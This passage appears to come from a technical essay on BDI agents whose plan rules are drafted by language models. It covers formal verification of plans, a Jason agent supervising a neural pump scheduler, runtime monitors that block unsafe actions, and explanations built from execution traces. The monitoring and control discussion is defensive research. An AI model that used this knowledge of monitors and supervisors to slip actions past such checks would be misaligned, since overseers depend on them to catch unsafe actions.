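Writing the formal rules took a few hours per benchmark, with a language model producing the first draft. The airline's policy became 24 rules. This is little work for an airline, but someone would have to repeat it for the post room, the hospital and every other place where such an agent works.

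### Could plan rules go through the same proofs?

A programmer could translate AgentSpeak rules into Soteria's format, but some features would be lost:

| | AgentSpeak plan rules | Soteria plan |
|---|---|---|
| Branching | the agent selects a rule for each subgoal | guards inside the plan |
| Repetition | a rule can post its own goal again | no loops |
| Subtasks | any applicable rule, including one added later | a particular sub-plan with a contract |
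| Success | the body has finished | a stated condition holds |
| New events | can start another intention | no separate intentions |

The ban on loops is a serious obstacle, because rule r5 moves the robot one step and posts the goal again, and the rule for finding home on the grid worked the same way. A programmer could hide such a loop inside a single action, `drive_to(Place)`, and promise in its contract that the robot arrives or reports a failure, but the proof would then depend on that promise.

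Contracts would also have to replace the loose connection between a subgoal and its rules. In AgentSpeak, a model could add another rule for `!at(Place)`, which would change every plan that uses this goal. If the goal had a contract, the software could check the new rule against it without redoing the other proofs. Steps with conditions that must hold afterwards, as in the agent of Lawton and colleagues, are a start, but a contract needs to specify more than the existence of some belief.

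### How long can a plan be?

According to Dantas and colleagues, existing verified systems handle plans of 5 to 30 actions. None of the studies they reviewed applied model checking to tasks such as repairing a large program, which can take hundreds of actions.

The number of possible runs is again the difficulty, because it can double with each action that may succeed or fail. Merging runs that reach the same state helps less when the rules depend on everything that happened earlier in the run.

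The range is what researchers have managed so far, and it depends on what they tried to prove. AgentProof, another tool in the review, checks workflows of up to 5,000 nodes in under a second, but it tests simpler properties and the workflow has to be fixed in advance.

Splitting a plan into sub-plans also makes it easier to verify. In a test with GPT-5.4-mini, sub-plans reduced the median size of a Soteria plan from 11 states to eight. The software fully verified 65 of 68 plans that used sub-plans, compared with 38 of 60 that didn't. This is encouraging for BDI agents, whose rules are usually short. g4 has only eight steps, although four of them are subgoals with their own rules.

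### A BDI agent as supervisor

A designer can let a learned component propose one action at a time and have a BDI agent approve or replace each one, instead of checking the component's plans. The agent's programmer-written rules stay fixed, so a model checker could examine them before execution, as it can any fixed agent program. A guarantee would cover only the situations in which those rules restrict the proposed action.

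The water-pump controller mentioned earlier works this way. Islam, Yao and colleagues, in *Neuro-Symbolic Pump Scheduling for Safe and Cost-efficient Water Distribution Networks*, tested it on a simulated water supply for a small city, where the tanks should stay between 20% and 80% full. Every hour, a neural network proposes which of five groups of pumps to switch on. A Jason agent goes through its rules in order:

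1. If a tank is outside its limits, correct it.
2. If a tank is about to leave them, act early.
3. If demand in a zone calls for it, adjust the pumps.
4. Otherwise, accept the network's proposal.

The table shows how often each tank was within its limits during one simulated week. The researchers left out tank 2, which the pumps don't affect.

| Controller | Tank 1 | Tank 3 | Tank 4 | Tank 5 | Tank 6 | Tank 7 | Average |
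|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 84% | 64% | 61% | 80% | 98% | 69% | 76% |
| With the BDI agent | 97% | 94% | 62% | 92% | 83% | 81% | 85% |

Tank 6 got worse because it shares its pumps with tank 7, and the rules cover only tank 7. The network had kept tank 6 within its limits almost all the time, but the supervisor overrode the network without taking tank 6 into account. A programmer could add the missing rule, but the supervisor, which was supposed to provide safety, still has the same weakness as other hand-written knowledge.

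The average cost score rose from 0.168 to 0.218, an increase of about 30% that Islam and colleagues call modest. The score is a transformed value, so the bill would not necessarily rise by the same percentage. Their statistical test treats 1,008 hourly readings as independent, but a tank's level depends heavily on its level an hour earlier, so one week of data is much weaker evidence than 1,008 independent readings would be.

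Even with the supervisor, the tanks were outside their limits 15% of the time, while Soteria's monitor prevented every violation it could detect. The tasks differ greatly in what happens after an action is blocked. A booking stays as it was if the monitor blocks its cancellation, but a tank continues to fill or empty whatever the supervisor blocks, so it needs a good action at the right time. The post robot is in between, since it can usually stop safely in a corridor but not in a closing lift door.

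### What can the agent explain afterwards?

When a mistake gets past all the checks, someone has to find out which rule caused it. BDI agents are well suited to this because the interpreter can record each belief, goal and selected rule in an execution trace as it runs.

Winikoff, Daoui and colleagues, in *AgentSpeaX*, define how to compute an explanation from a trace. For the robot's decision to take the card, it could include:

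- the goals it was pursuing, `deliver(p7, lab)` and `enter(lab)`
- the condition that made g4 applicable, namely that the robot did not believe the lab was unlocked
- the condition that ruled out r8, which requires an unlocked room

Each item has a time stamp, because a robot may fetch the card every evening for slightly different reasons. The explanation can also include a preference for one applicable rule over another if the trace records it. The prototype explains a cleaning robot's actions correctly, but its designers converted the trace by hand for this example, although they had already automated the recording of traces in Jason.

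Davies and Esfandiari's *Ex-Plan* explains why an agent did one thing rather than another by comparing two rules. In their example, a household robot orders beer from a shop, and its owner asks why it didn't get one from the fridge. The software finds the rule that led to the order and the most similar rule that would have fetched a beer from the fridge, which requires the belief that beer is available there. It then searches backwards through the execution trace for the moment the robot lost that belief, which was when it reached the fridge and found it empty.

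Davies and Esfandiari tested this on three small scripted examples and did not ask users whether the answers helped. Short answers still seem worthwhile, since in a study they cite by Winikoff, a full explanation sometimes left people less confident in the system than no explanation did.

Generated rules complicate both methods. Ex-Plan assumes that the plan library doesn't change after the agent starts, so it might compare g4 with a rule that didn't exist yet when the robot decided. This should be fairly easy to fix, because Ex-Plan's traces already record when each rule enters the library. Winikoff and colleagues warn that plans from language models may weaken traceability because such plans lack a stable symbolic structure. But once the model's answer has become an AgentSpeak rule, the trace can show when the agent selected it and which beliefs made it applicable, as for any other rule.

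The trace can't show why the model wrote the rule that way. If the receptionist asks why the robot came for her card instead of calling a technician, Ex-Plan will find no rule for calling a technician and have nothing to compare. The model may have considered that option and rejected it, or never considered it. Someone could ask the model, but its answer would be newly generated text that the trace couldn't confirm.

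The agent can at least keep better records. With each generated rule, it could store the prompt, the model's name and version, the full answer and the result of every check. A programmer who finds the missing card on the robot could then see that g4 passed its simulation, and that the simulated card always worked.
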